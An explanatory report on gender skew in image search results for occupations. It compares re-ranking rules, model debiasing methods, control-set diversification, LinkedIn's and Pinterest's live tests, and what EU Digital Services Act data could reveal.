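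Gandhi and colleagues point out that generic pictures of doctors can mislead by overstating how diverse the profession is or by reinforcing a narrow stereotype. Viewers often take such pictures as a reflection of reality. The objection that gender-balanced results can misrepresent an occupation therefore applies equally to results that are more male than the workforce. Only results that match the workforce's gender mix avoid it.

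### Are relevance scores neutral?

Even an unadjusted ranking reflects choices about which captions to learn from and which clicks to count, because those choices shape the relevance scores. For example, Kong and colleagues used CLIP to score Google's pictures for Kay and colleagues' 45 occupations against the word "engineer", then grouped the pictures by score into bands of about 30. The higher the band, the more of its pictures showed men.

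Some of that pattern is legitimate, because the pictures that came from a search for "engineer" were mostly of men and ought to score highly. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between women and men within the results for the same job, and found only a small gap. The scores do add some skew, but it may be slight.

This reply also doesn't settle which mix is right. Someone who favours ranking by relevance could accept that the scores are skewed and ask engineers to remove gender's influence from them, without imposing a proportion on the results. Several methods try to do that, but they have target mixes of their own.

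### Three rules for reordering a list

Feng and Shah proposed three rules that work on a finished list of results, so they can sit on top of any search engine.

The first method is random swapping, which goes down the list and gives each picture a fixed probability, ε, of changing places with a randomly chosen picture below it. It requires no gender labels or target. It helps when one gender is bunched at the top or bottom, because it brings every part of the list closer to the overall mix, but it can't correct the overall mix itself. If 20% of the pictures show women and the target is 40%, a perfect shuffle still gives about 20% at every depth.

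The second rule makes swaps less likely for relevant pictures. A picture at position i in a list of L pictures has the weight

W = (1 − i/L) / log₂(i + 1)

and swaps with probability ρ × (1 − W), where ρ sets how much swapping there is overall. With 200 pictures and ρ = 0.6, the first picture has a 0.3% chance of being swapped when its turn comes, the second 23%, the tenth 44% and the hundredth 55%. "Relevance" here is only the position that the search engine gave the picture. The rule therefore protects the engine's own order, including any skew near the top.

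The third rule, which Feng and Shah call fairness-greedy, needs a gender label for every picture and a target mix. It leaves the first picture where it is. For each later position, it compares the mix so far with the target and moves up the highest-ranked remaining picture of whichever gender is below its target share. The pictures in between move down one place.

#### A worked example

Take ten pictures with women at positions 6, 8 and 10, and a target of 30% women.

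| New position | Women so far | Gender that is short | Picture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Not checked | Man, stays at 1 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 (0%) | Women | Woman from 6 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | Men | Man from 2 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 (33%) | Men | Man from 3 |
| 5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | Women | Woman from 8 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 (40%) | Men | Man from 4 |
| 7 | 2 of 6 (33%) | Men | Man from 5 |
| 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | Women | Woman from 10 |
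| 9 | 3 of 8 (38%) | Men | Man from 7 |
| 10 | 3 of 9 (33%) | Men | Man from 9 |

The women move to positions 2, 5 and 8, and no man drops more than two places. Women are still three of the ten, but the first five pictures now include two women instead of none. The gap between the target and women's share of the pictures up to each position, averaged over the ten positions, falls from 19 percentage points to 8.

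The rule can run out of pictures of women to move up. In the example, if the target were 50% and ties went to men, the women would move to positions 2, 4 and 6, and the last four pictures would all show men. The rule can also overshoot the target at the top of the page. Only 2.4% of mechanics were women in Pew Research Center's data, but if the first picture showed a man, the rule would put a woman second because the share of women so far would be zero. The next woman would appear at position 43.

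The rule does not limit how far a picture can move up. If the highest-ranked picture of a woman is at position 150, it still moves to position 2, however poorly it fits the search.

#### What the tests found

Feng and Shah tested the rules on the top 200 Google results for ten occupations, with "United States" added to each query. They scored each list by its average divergence from the workforce mix, where lower is better. The table shows results averaged over repeated runs, at the strongest setting for each kind of swapping (ε or ρ = 0.6).

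| Query, plus "United States" | Original | Random swaps | Swaps protecting relevance | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Cook | 0.149 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.017 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
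| Computer programmer | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.034 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Police officer | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Engineer | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.020 |

The greedy rule reduced the divergence for all ten queries, from 0.116 to 0.035 on average. For "CEO United States" it fell from 0.172 to 0.021. Random swaps made six queries worse. The swaps that protect relevance made five worse and barely reduced the average divergence, from 0.116 to 0.115. Some of the increases were tiny, such as the one for teachers, and the results varied a lot from run to run. Still, the pattern makes sense, because shuffling a list that is already close to its target tends to move it further away.

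Feng and Shah also ran FA\*IR, an established fair-ranking method. It beat the greedy rule for teachers (0.085) but raised the divergence for police officers from 0.049 to 0.088. It came second to the greedy rule on the other queries, except for cooks and biologists, where it was a close third.

The scoring favours the greedy rule because the rule corrects the gender mix so far at each position, and the divergence averages that same quantity. The rule and the score also appear to use the same gender labels, so a woman wrongly labelled as a man would not count as an error. The remaining divergence for nurses and teachers may come from a shortage of one gender among the 200 pictures.

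The larger gap in the evidence is that Feng and Shah did not measure how much relevance the reordered lists lost or show the lists to users. Kay and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would notice a change in the gender mix, but it used pages of eight pictures and did not test lists reordered by a rule.

### Changing the model

Re-ranking doesn't change the relevance scores. Wang and colleagues tried to make the scores themselves depend less on gender, using one method that changes how a model is trained and another that edits a trained model.

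#### Balanced sampling

When a model trains on a mostly male collection, most of the non-matching pictures it compares with a caption's correct picture are also of men. For captions that mention no gender, Wang and colleagues' FairSample method draws the non-matching picture from pictures of men half the time and from pictures of women the other half. It samples as usual for captions that mention a gender, so that the model can still find "a female surfboarder".

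Applying the method in full to the model SCAN reduced its gender bias by 22.5% on the Flickr30K collection, but the share of searches that found the right picture in the top ten also fell by 10.9%. Wang and colleagues considered that loss too large and mixed the two training rules, giving the balanced one a weight of 0.4.

#### Removing gender-related features

Retraining a model like CLIP takes a lot of computing, so the second method only deletes part of its output. CLIP turns each picture and each query into a list of about 500 numbers. Wang and colleagues measured how much each number reveals about the gender of the people shown (its mutual information with gender) and dropped the 100 most revealing ones from both lists.

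In the earlier example with two-number vectors, deleting the second number, which stood for gender, would give the male and the female engineer the same score. In a real model, gender is spread over many numbers that also carry other information, so deleting them makes the search less accurate. When Wang and colleagues deleted too many of these numbers, the share of searches with the right picture in the top ten fell from 86% to 34%.

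With 100 numbers removed, the average gap between CLIP's scores for women and men in Kay and colleagues' pictures of occupations fell from 0.011 to 0.006. The gap grew for doctors and police officers but stayed below 0.01.

The table shows the results for gender-neutral captions on Flickr30K. The share of men comes from the published bias scores and covers pictures that show only one gender. The last row shows Kong and colleagues' method, which balances the search results after CLIP scores them.

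| Method | Men in the top ten | Right picture came first | Right picture in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 70% | 41.4% | 79.1% |
| SCAN with balanced sampling | 68% | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| CLIP | 68% | 67.2% | 93.6% |
| CLIP without gender-related features | 65% | 63.9% | 91.3% |
| CLIP with balancing after retrieval | 58% | 41.2% | 92.6% |

Both of Wang and colleagues' methods cut men's share of the top ten images by only two or three percentage points, and the right picture came first less often.

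The accuracy columns probably overstate the harm to users, because the test accepts only one picture as correct for each caption. If the original picture for "a person with a red helmet" showed a man, the test counts a picture of a woman in a red helmet as a mistake, though it may serve the user just as well.

More accurate search methods are not always less balanced. *MASS* (2025), a method that makes image-text models rely less on typical wording, was tested using Wang and colleagues' setup on a different image collection, MS-COCO. It found the right picture far more often than the methods compared with it, and its gender bias was close to the lowest among methods not designed to reduce that bias.

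### Why a gender-blind score still gives a skewed page

Kong and colleagues explain why removing gender from the scores does so little. Suppose a collection has 700 pictures of men and 300 of women, and the relevance score has no connection with gender at all. The 100 highest-scoring pictures are then in effect a random draw with respect to gender, so about 70 of them will show men. In symbols,

P(man | high score) = P(man)

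A gender-blind score therefore does have a target mix, which is whatever mix the collection happens to contain.

That is what they found when they applied Wang and colleagues' deletion method to the 45 occupations. The link between score and gender almost disappeared, but most pages still had a surplus of men of around 0.4, or 70 men to 30 women. Kong and colleagues say this is exactly the mix of the whole collection. (Elsewhere they give its ratio of men to women as roughly 61 to 49, which would be 55% men, so the true figure is unclear.)

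Whether such a page counts as biased depends on the measure. Kong and colleagues measure the distance from an equal split. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a more recent paper on correcting image-text models, compares the results with the collection. For each query it takes the larger of the two values of

|ln(share in the results / share in the collection)|

for women and for men, and then averages over the queries. In a collection with 70% men, a page with 70% men scores zero. A perfectly even page scores 0.51, the same as a page with 82% men. A method that does well on one measure can therefore look poor on the other, and a claim that a method "reduces bias" means little until its target is known.

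### Balancing pairs after retrieval

Kong and colleagues' own method, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, aims at an equal split and leaves the model untouched. Software first sorts the collection into pictures of men, pictures of women, and pictures where gender doesn't apply or isn't visible, such as cartoons or people in full protective gear. The method then builds the page step by step:

1. It takes the highest-scoring remaining picture from each of the three groups.
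2. It averages the scores of the man and the woman.
3. If the average is higher than the score of the third picture, it adds the man and the woman together. Otherwise it adds the third picture alone.

Suppose the top-scoring picture of a man scores 0.31, the top-scoring picture of a woman 0.27, and the top-scoring picture without a visible gender 0.28. The man's and woman's pictures average 0.29, which is higher than 0.28, so both are shown, even though the woman's picture scores lower than the one left out.

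To guess gender, Kong and colleagues either trained a small classifier or used CLIP itself, for example by checking whether a picture better fits "male engineer" or "female engineer". They tested both on the pictures from 2013. The second column converts their bias score into the average split between the majority and minority gender on a page of 100 pictures.

| Method | Majority to minority | Share of correct pictures found |
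|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 81 to 19 | 58.3% |
| Gender-related features removed | 69 to 31 | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62 to 38 | 44.0% |
| Balanced pairs, gender from a classifier | 57 to 43 | 50.3% |
| Balanced pairs, gender guessed from prompts | 53 to 47 | 46.1% |
| Balanced pairs, human gender labels | 50 to 50 | 49.1% |

(Adversarial training means training the model against a second program that tries to detect gender from its output.)

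Balancing pairs came closest to an even split, with accuracy similar to the other two corrections. It retrieved 46% to 50% of the correct pictures, compared with 44% and 47% for the others, but this was still 8 to 12 percentage points below unchanged CLIP.

Part of that loss is unavoidable. The correct pictures for a job appear to be the ones Google returned for it in 2013. If 81 of those 100 pictures show men, an evenly split page of 100 can include at most 50 of the men and all 19 women, so even a perfect method could find only 69% of the correct pictures. It would have to fill the page with 31 women from searches for other jobs. Some may be plausible engineers, but they would all count as wrong.

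Balancing with human labels lowered the score by less than four points (46.2% to 42.4%) on the pictures that Celis and Keswani collected in 2019, which were less lopsided. This fits the explanation that how much an equal split lowers the score depends on how many good pictures of the minority gender the collection holds.

Most of the loss of accuracy is in the first position. On Flickr30K, the share of searches where the right picture came first dropped from 67.2% to 41.2%, while the share with the right picture in the top ten hardly changed. With room for only one picture, the method can't show a pair, so it picks one gender at random.

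Kong and colleagues also note that the method assumes every query is neutral, so it cannot recognise one like "male doctor", where balancing would be wrong. It also needs software that can label gender reliably. An engine could soften the effect by adding a pair only some of the time and otherwise taking the highest-scoring picture, with the frequency setting the trade-off between relevance and balance.

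### Steering the mix without gender labels

Errors in gender labels can leave a re-ranking method with little effect. Celis and Keswani tested a simple rule that selects equal numbers of images labelled "female" and "male" by software with an error rate of about 30%. Anti-stereotypical images made up only 36% of the resulting pages, compared with 30% on Google.

Re-ranking by gender can leave a page unbalanced if the software often mislabels people. As a rough example, suppose 27% of the pictures for a job show women, and the software mislabels 30% of the women and 30% of the men. Most of the pictures it labels "female" would then show men, because there are so many more men to mislabel. A page that is half women according to the software's labels would really be about 30% women.

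Celis and Keswani's own method avoids labels by using a control set, a small collection of photographs that people choose for their visible diversity. For the occupations they used sets of 12 or 24 pictures. Each picture I in the search results gets a separate score for every control picture F:

score = (1 − α) × distance from the query + α × distance from F

A lower score is better. α sets the weight of diversity relative to relevance, and they used α = 0.5. The method then takes the best-scoring picture for each control picture in turn, skipping duplicates, until the page is full. Nobody has to label the results. If half of the control pictures show women, about half of the places should go to pictures that resemble them.

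This method, called QS-balanced, raised the share of anti-stereotypical images in the top 50 from 30% on Google to 45%. A second version that also avoids near-duplicates reached 45% too. Both results come from the best-performing of four control sets, so a set chosen in advance might do worse.

The average hides where the change happened. Women made up only 35% of the people on the QS-balanced pages, fewer than the 45% on Google. Solving the same pair of equations as for the earlier comparison of 2013 and 2019 gives women's share in each kind of job:

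| Results | Mostly male jobs | Mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2019 | About 27% | About 66% |
| QS-balanced | About 32% | About 39% |

Most of the gain in anti-stereotypical images therefore came from adding men to pages for jobs that women mostly do. Women became a minority on those pages, although the control set had equal numbers of women and men. The method succeeded on the measure Celis and Keswani chose, but it failed if the aim was to make women more visible.

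Relevance also fell by more than the paper's phrase "minimal cost to accuracy" suggests. Celis and Keswani measured how closely each page resembled ten reference photographs of the job. Google's results scored 0.48, their method's results scored 0.38, and pictures chosen only for diversity, without regard to the query, scored 0.30. By this measure, the method lost more than half of Google's advantage over the diversity-only pictures.

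A second test used celebrity photographs and searches for features such as "smiling". The 50 most relevant results for "smiling" were all women, and QS-balanced replaced about a third of them with men. Across all the features, the share of results with the right feature fell from 93% to 88%. A rule that used more accurate gender labels to force an equal split lowered it to 80%.

#### Who chooses the control set?

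The composition of the control set replaces a numerical target. When Celis and Keswani put more pictures of a minority group into the set, more of that group appeared in the results. They argue that choosing the set should involve the affected communities, and that a company using the method should let the public examine its control sets. A third party could also run the method outside the search engine, for instance as a browser extension that reorders Google's results.

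The control sets that worked for occupations did poorly on the celebrity photographs, so someone would have to maintain sets for different kinds of search. Fair rankers can also be manipulated, like other ranking systems, and Celis and Keswani warn that a control set chosen with hostile intent could do more harm than good.

### When there is nothing to promote

The methods described so far work only if there are suitable pictures to move up. Tanjim, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Generating and Controlling Diversity in Image Search*, found no relevant pictures on Google when they searched for a male Asian administrative assistant or a Black female machine operator. Some other searches, such as one for a female Asian plumber, returned inappropriate portrayals, much like the sexualised construction workers that Kay and colleagues noticed.

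They proposed filling such gaps with synthetic images. They collected 8,113 stock photographs of people in 14 occupations and trained an image generator that takes an occupation, a gender and a race as input. The collection had the same gaps as the search results, with only one Asian male administrative assistant and no Black female machine operators, so they showed the generator rare combinations more often during training. They altered the repeated images slightly so that it would not memorise them.

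Paid raters then judged 100 pictures from the best version. They recognised the intended gender in 88%, the race in 69% and the occupation in 44%, but all three in only 27%. A search engine would have had to check each picture before using it.

Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the 27% is a poor guide to what they can do now. The harder problem is what they produce when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Gupta and Brown found that four versions of Stable Diffusion under-represented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, compared with the workforce. A search engine that filled gaps in its results with images from such a model, prompted only with the job title, would probably widen the skew. Naming the gender in the prompt avoids this, but someone still has to choose the target mix of women and men.

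Synthetic pictures also strengthen the objection that balancing results misinforms people. A generated photograph of a female plumber doesn't show a real plumber, though neither does a stock photograph of a model in overalls.

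## Have changes made by search engines reduced the skew?

Google's results for "CEO" showed far more women by early 2022 than in 2013, but the cause is unclear. Researchers credit Google with a deliberate fix. Google has confirmed changing the range of skin tones in its results, but none of its known public statements confirms a change to the gender mix for occupations. The changes to live services that have published measurements were made by LinkedIn and Pinterest, and neither company was trying to balance women and men in pictures of jobs.

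### What has Google confirmed?

Feng and Shah write that Google shifted the gender mix for "CEO" and some other occupations after Kay and colleagues' study drew attention. The University of Washington press release about Feng and Shah's work says that Google "claimed to have fixed this issue". Neither source cites a statement from the company. Google declined to comment on the original study, according to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms.

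Google does not announce every change to its search engine, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it did nothing about the skew. The company told Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral in October 2021, that it had made more than 4,800 improvements to its search engine in 2020. It also confirmed a change to image search that it had never formally announced, which aimed to show a wider range of skin tones for beauty searches such as "professional hairstyles" and simple ones such as "woman" and "happy family". In May 2022, Google announced that it was extending this to broad searches about people. Google did not mention the balance of women and men or give figures for the effect in either statement.

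Google has openly addressed gender in another product, Google Translate, which used to translate a gender-neutral Turkish sentence as "he is a doctor". It now offers both "she" and "he" versions, according to *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a study of AI-generated pictures of occupations.

Even the confirmed change is hard to evaluate. Gleason and colleagues collected their images in August 2022, three months after the announcement. Between 63% and 69% of Google's images fell within the three lightest of ten skin shades. Google's average shade was 3.19, slightly darker than Bing's 2.99. But nobody had measured the same searches before the change, so the gap between the two search engines could be older than Google's announcement.

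If search engines fixed their results for chief executives, they probably did so well after 2015. In summer 2018, Pew Research Center still found that women made up about 10% of the people in image results for "chief executive", and a Valley News report on that audit described many male faces at the top of the results for "CEO".

The change also went beyond one query. Between 2013 and 2019, women's share of the pictures for Kay and colleagues' 52 mostly male jobs rose by about 16 percentage points on average. If Google had raised women's share by 50 points for only five well-known queries, the average would have risen by less than five points. A general change in ranking or a change in the pictures available could explain the rise. According to the University of Washington (2015), Getty Images launched a new collection of pictures of working women in 2014.

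### Feng and Shah's query test

Feng and Shah tested whether the improvement for "CEO" would hold after a small change to the query. They chose ten occupations that Kay and colleagues had studied, including nurse, cook, truck driver and chief executive officer. They searched for each with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu, Naver (a South Korean engine) and Yandex, and saved the top 200 pictures where an engine returned that many.

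This design yields at most 16,000 pictures, but the paper reports more than 18,000, so the total probably includes extra searches such as "CEO" and "CEO UK". The paper also shows Bing results, but only as screenshots.

The longer queries were adversarial attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a system fail. Feng and Shah reasoned that an engine with a systematic fix would match the workforce's gender balance for both versions of a query, and that a match for only the short version would mean the fix was superficial.

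| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| "CEO" | Google's results matched the workforce, and Bing's also looked fixed |
| "CEO United States" | Almost all men in the screenshots from Google and Bing |
| "CEO UK" | All men in the screenshots from Google and Bing |
| "CEO" against "chief executive officer" | Different shares of women, especially with "United States" added |
| Programmer, engineer, nurse and truck driver, with and without "United States" | Different shares of women on all four engines, especially in the top 50 |

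"Almost all men" describes only the screenshots, not all 200 pictures. The list for "CEO United States" scored 0.172 on Feng and Shah's measure of distance from the workforce. If women were spread evenly through the list, that score would correspond to about 8% or 9% women, compared with 28% in the workforce. The true share could differ if women were concentrated near the top or bottom.

#### How much of the difference is chance?

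Some of the differences between queries could be noise, especially near the top of the page. If two unrelated lists each drew on a pool with 20% women, the share of women in their top 20 results would differ by about ten percentage points on average by chance alone, and in their top 200 by about three. Feng and Shah found that the gap between "CEO" and "chief executive officer" narrowed further down the list, as it would by chance. They call the difference significant but report no statistical test.

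Their simulations give a rough standard for the other jobs. Randomly shuffled lists of 200 pictures with exactly the right mix of women and men scored 0.052 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.028. When "United States" was added to the search, Google's results for engineers (0.040), police officers (0.049) and truck drivers (0.056) were about as close to the workforce as those shuffled lists. The other seven jobs scored between 0.114 and 0.189, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is only approximate because the simulated lists had equal numbers of women and men.

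The paper gives these scores only for the queries with "United States". Its charts show that adding those words changed the results, but the scores don't show by how much for each job.

### A superficial fix, or different people?

Feng and Shah conclude that Google and the other engines had not fixed the bias systematically. But a search for "CEO United States" may return a different group of people than a search for "CEO". A stock agency would caption a posed photograph "CEO" or "businesswoman" but has little reason to add the country. Pages that contain both "CEO" and "United States" are more likely to be news stories and rankings about the heads of large American companies, few of whom are women. Pew Research Center put women at 4.8% of Fortune 500 chief executives, compared with 28% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' much broader category.

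Google's explanations of image search fit this reading. PPC Land's *Google admits search engine algorithm challenges amid bias controversy* quotes a company statement that search engines "rely primarily on the text surrounding the image". This can produce misleading results. One complaint was that searches for "white couples" returned many interracial couples. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019), Google's Danny Sullivan explains that people who post pictures of white couples usually write only "couples", and mention "white" when the couple is mixed. Adding a word to a search therefore favors pages whose writers had a reason to use it.

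A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Let h be the share of the pictures that show heads of Fortune 500 companies, and suppose that the rest match the broader workforce. Then

women's share (%) = 28 − 23.2 × h

Women would make up 8% or 9% of the pictures only if h were between 82% and 86%. That is plausible for a page of mostly news photographs, but Feng and Shah did not check who the people in the pictures were.

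Searches for legislatures give the rival reading some support. They also return pictures of real people from a defined group, and Rohrbach and colleagues found that women's share of the pictures was, on average, close to their share of the seats. However, a page about a particular woman often shows men too. The Swiss election audit, *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, found that searches for female candidates returned as many men as women. Pages about female chief executives could likewise include male colleagues, which would push women's share of the pictures below their share of the group.

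This explanation works less well for the other occupations. Nurses and truck drivers have no obvious equivalent of the Fortune 500, yet adding "United States" to the query also changed women's share of their results. The added words may still have brought up different kinds of pages, such as recruitment advertisements or historical photographs. Across the ten jobs and four engines, the longer queries sometimes returned too many women and sometimes too few. That looks more like sensitivity to wording than the return of a single bias that Google had hidden.

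Feng and Shah's test therefore shows that auditing one query can't establish that a search engine has fixed its results for an occupation, but it doesn't show that Google patched the query "CEO". Researchers could separate the two readings of "CEO United States" by identifying the people pictured and comparing each group with its own benchmark. Even if the results were accurate for heads of large firms, a user who added the country just to get American pictures would still see mostly men.

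### What has happened since 2022?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Feng and Shah's test. The audits with later images addressed different questions. Gleason and colleagues studied ordinary people's searches, and Gandhi and colleagues searched only for eye doctors.

Google now also places AI Overviews, which are answers written by AI, above many ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found them on 51.5% of queries in a collection resembling what real users type. They were more common for questions than for broad topics, so someone who asks what a chief executive does is more likely to see one than someone who types only "chief executive". The study measured text answers in ordinary search, not image results, so it doesn't show whether AI Overviews affect which pictures people see.

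AI-generated pictures could also affect the gender mix when publishers post them and search engines index them. If a fraction g of the results is generated, then

women's share = (1 − g) × share in the other pictures + g × share in the generated pictures

In balanced professions, women were about 32% of the people in the pictures that Contreras generated in 2025. If such pictures made up a tenth of the search results for an evenly split job, and the rest were exactly balanced, women's share would fall from 50% to about 48%. If they made up half, it would fall to about 41%. No published audit appears to have counted the generated pictures in results for job titles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

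### LinkedIn's searches for job candidates

LinkedIn has published a test of gender-aware ranking on a live service, but the service, Recruiter, ranks people rather than images. Employers use it to search for members who might fit a job. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a ranking that aims to match the gender mix among all members who meet the search criteria. If 30% of the matching members are women, about 30% of the top results should be women, however many results are counted.

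At each position k, the rule calculates a minimum and a maximum number for each gender with target share p:

minimum = p × k, rounded down; maximum = p × k, rounded up

If either gender is below its minimum, LinkedIn's rule takes the highest-scoring candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate of any gender that has not reached its maximum. In a list of ten with women at positions 6, 8 and 10 and a target of 30% women, LinkedIn's rule moves the women to positions 4, 7 and 10, whereas Feng and Shah's greedy rule moves them to 2, 5 and 8. LinkedIn's rule changes the original order less because it acts only when one gender is about to fall below its minimum.

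For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave a random half of hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users the new ranking.

| Measure | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Skew against the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent and accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, not significant |

A list counts as "representative" only if both genders meet their minimums at every position. Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between a gender's share of the top 100 and its target share. If the logarithms are natural, as the paper specifies, the worse-off gender rose on average from about 77% of its target to 99%. However, the paper's worked example uses base 10, and if the published figures do too, the rise was from 55% to 97%. These averages don't show how often the worse-off gender was women.

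LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all Recruiter users. According to *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), the company later began detecting and mitigating bias in all its AI systems.

The test shows that a company can correct a ranking on a large service without measurably reducing use. The published results don't separate messages by the recipient's gender, so they don't show that more women received messages or jobs.

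The choice of target also limits what the result means for image search. LinkedIn can count the qualified members in its own database, but an image search engine has no list of real engineers. The nearest equivalent is the gender mix of the pictures that match the query, which already reflects the skew of the web. If 9% of those pictures showed women, LinkedIn's rule would spread the women evenly through the results but keep their share at about 9%.

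### Pinterest's range of skin tones

A closer parallel comes from Pinterest, where people search for and save pictures. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company widened the range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. The main measure is the share of searches whose top results include every skin-tone range at least once. Pictures without visible skin don't count.

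The first method takes the best remaining picture from each skin-tone range in turn. A later method, called a determinantal point process, weighs how well each picture fits against how similar the chosen pictures are to one another. Pinterest also changed retrieval, the earlier step that narrows billions of pictures to a few hundred or thousand candidates. If that step finds too few pictures with a given range of skin tones, the later ranking can't add more.

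| Part of Pinterest | What changed | Date | Diversity measure | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Taking turns | October 2020 | +250% | Rose |
| Search | Weighing fit against similarity | April 2021 | Little change | Rose |
| Search | Retrieval | August 2022 | +14% | Rose |
| Related products | Taking turns | September–November 2020 | +270% | No change |
| Related products | Weighing fit against similarity | March–April 2022 | Small fall | Clicks and saves rose by more than 5% |
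| New users' first page | Taking turns | September 2021 | +650% | No change |

These are relative changes from randomised tests, and the paper doesn't include the starting levels. But a share can't exceed 100%, so the increases imply upper limits on those levels. A 250% increase multiplies the share by 3.5, so at most 29% of the searches covered every range before the first change. For new users' first pages, the starting level was at most 13%.

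Silva and colleagues conclude that some recommender systems may be able to increase diversity without making results worse for users, whereas most of the laboratory tests of gender re-ranking found a loss of accuracy. But the laboratory tests count a picture as wrong if it isn't the expected one, while Pinterest's tests measure whether people use the results. A range of skin tones may also be more useful to someone looking for make-up ideas than a balance of women and men is to someone looking for one picture of an engineer.

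Pinterest's measure is also too lenient to show whether image results for jobs are skewed. If it applied to gender, it would count a page for "CEO" with nine men and one woman in the top ten as fully diverse.

Pinterest's method of choosing when to act could transfer more easily. The company diversifies results only in categories where its research shows users want diversity. Gleason and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, having found that fewer than 5% of the searches in their panel were open-ended searches about people. An engine wouldn't need to run resource-intensive corrections on the rest.

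### What could European regulation reveal?

The European Union's Digital Services Act could give outsiders evidence that audits can't collect. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the European Commission and national regulators share responsibility for enforcing the act.

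Companies publish reports on these assessments. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) came out in January 2025, and its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) followed in December, earlier than the Act required. To help answer the question of gender skew, such a report would need to give separate figures for image search, with dates and methods, rather than a general description of how the company promotes fair results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the first reports that nineteen platforms and search engines published in late 2024 and found that they largely lacked detail on data, metrics and methods.

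The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests under the new rules. It asked Google for data on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. A request about image search would be most useful if it covered the following:

| What outsiders can't tell | Data that could show it |
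|---|---|
| Whether Google changed "CEO" alone or many queries | Dated records of ranking changes and the queries they affected |
| Whether the skew comes from the web or from ranking | The gender mix among all matching pictures, before and after ranking |
| Whether clicks favour the stereotype | Clicks on pictures of women and men shown in the same position |
| Whether a change helped | Results from the company's own before-and-after tests |

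Researchers would still have to label the people in the pictures, unless the company had already done so. They would also have to show that skewed pictures of jobs pose a risk within the EU, where most of the American workforce data in the existing audits doesn't apply. And records from 2015 to 2019, when the results for "CEO" probably changed, may no longer exist.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* describes the regulators' first annual overview. Later editions are expected to improve by drawing on research that uses the new data access rules.
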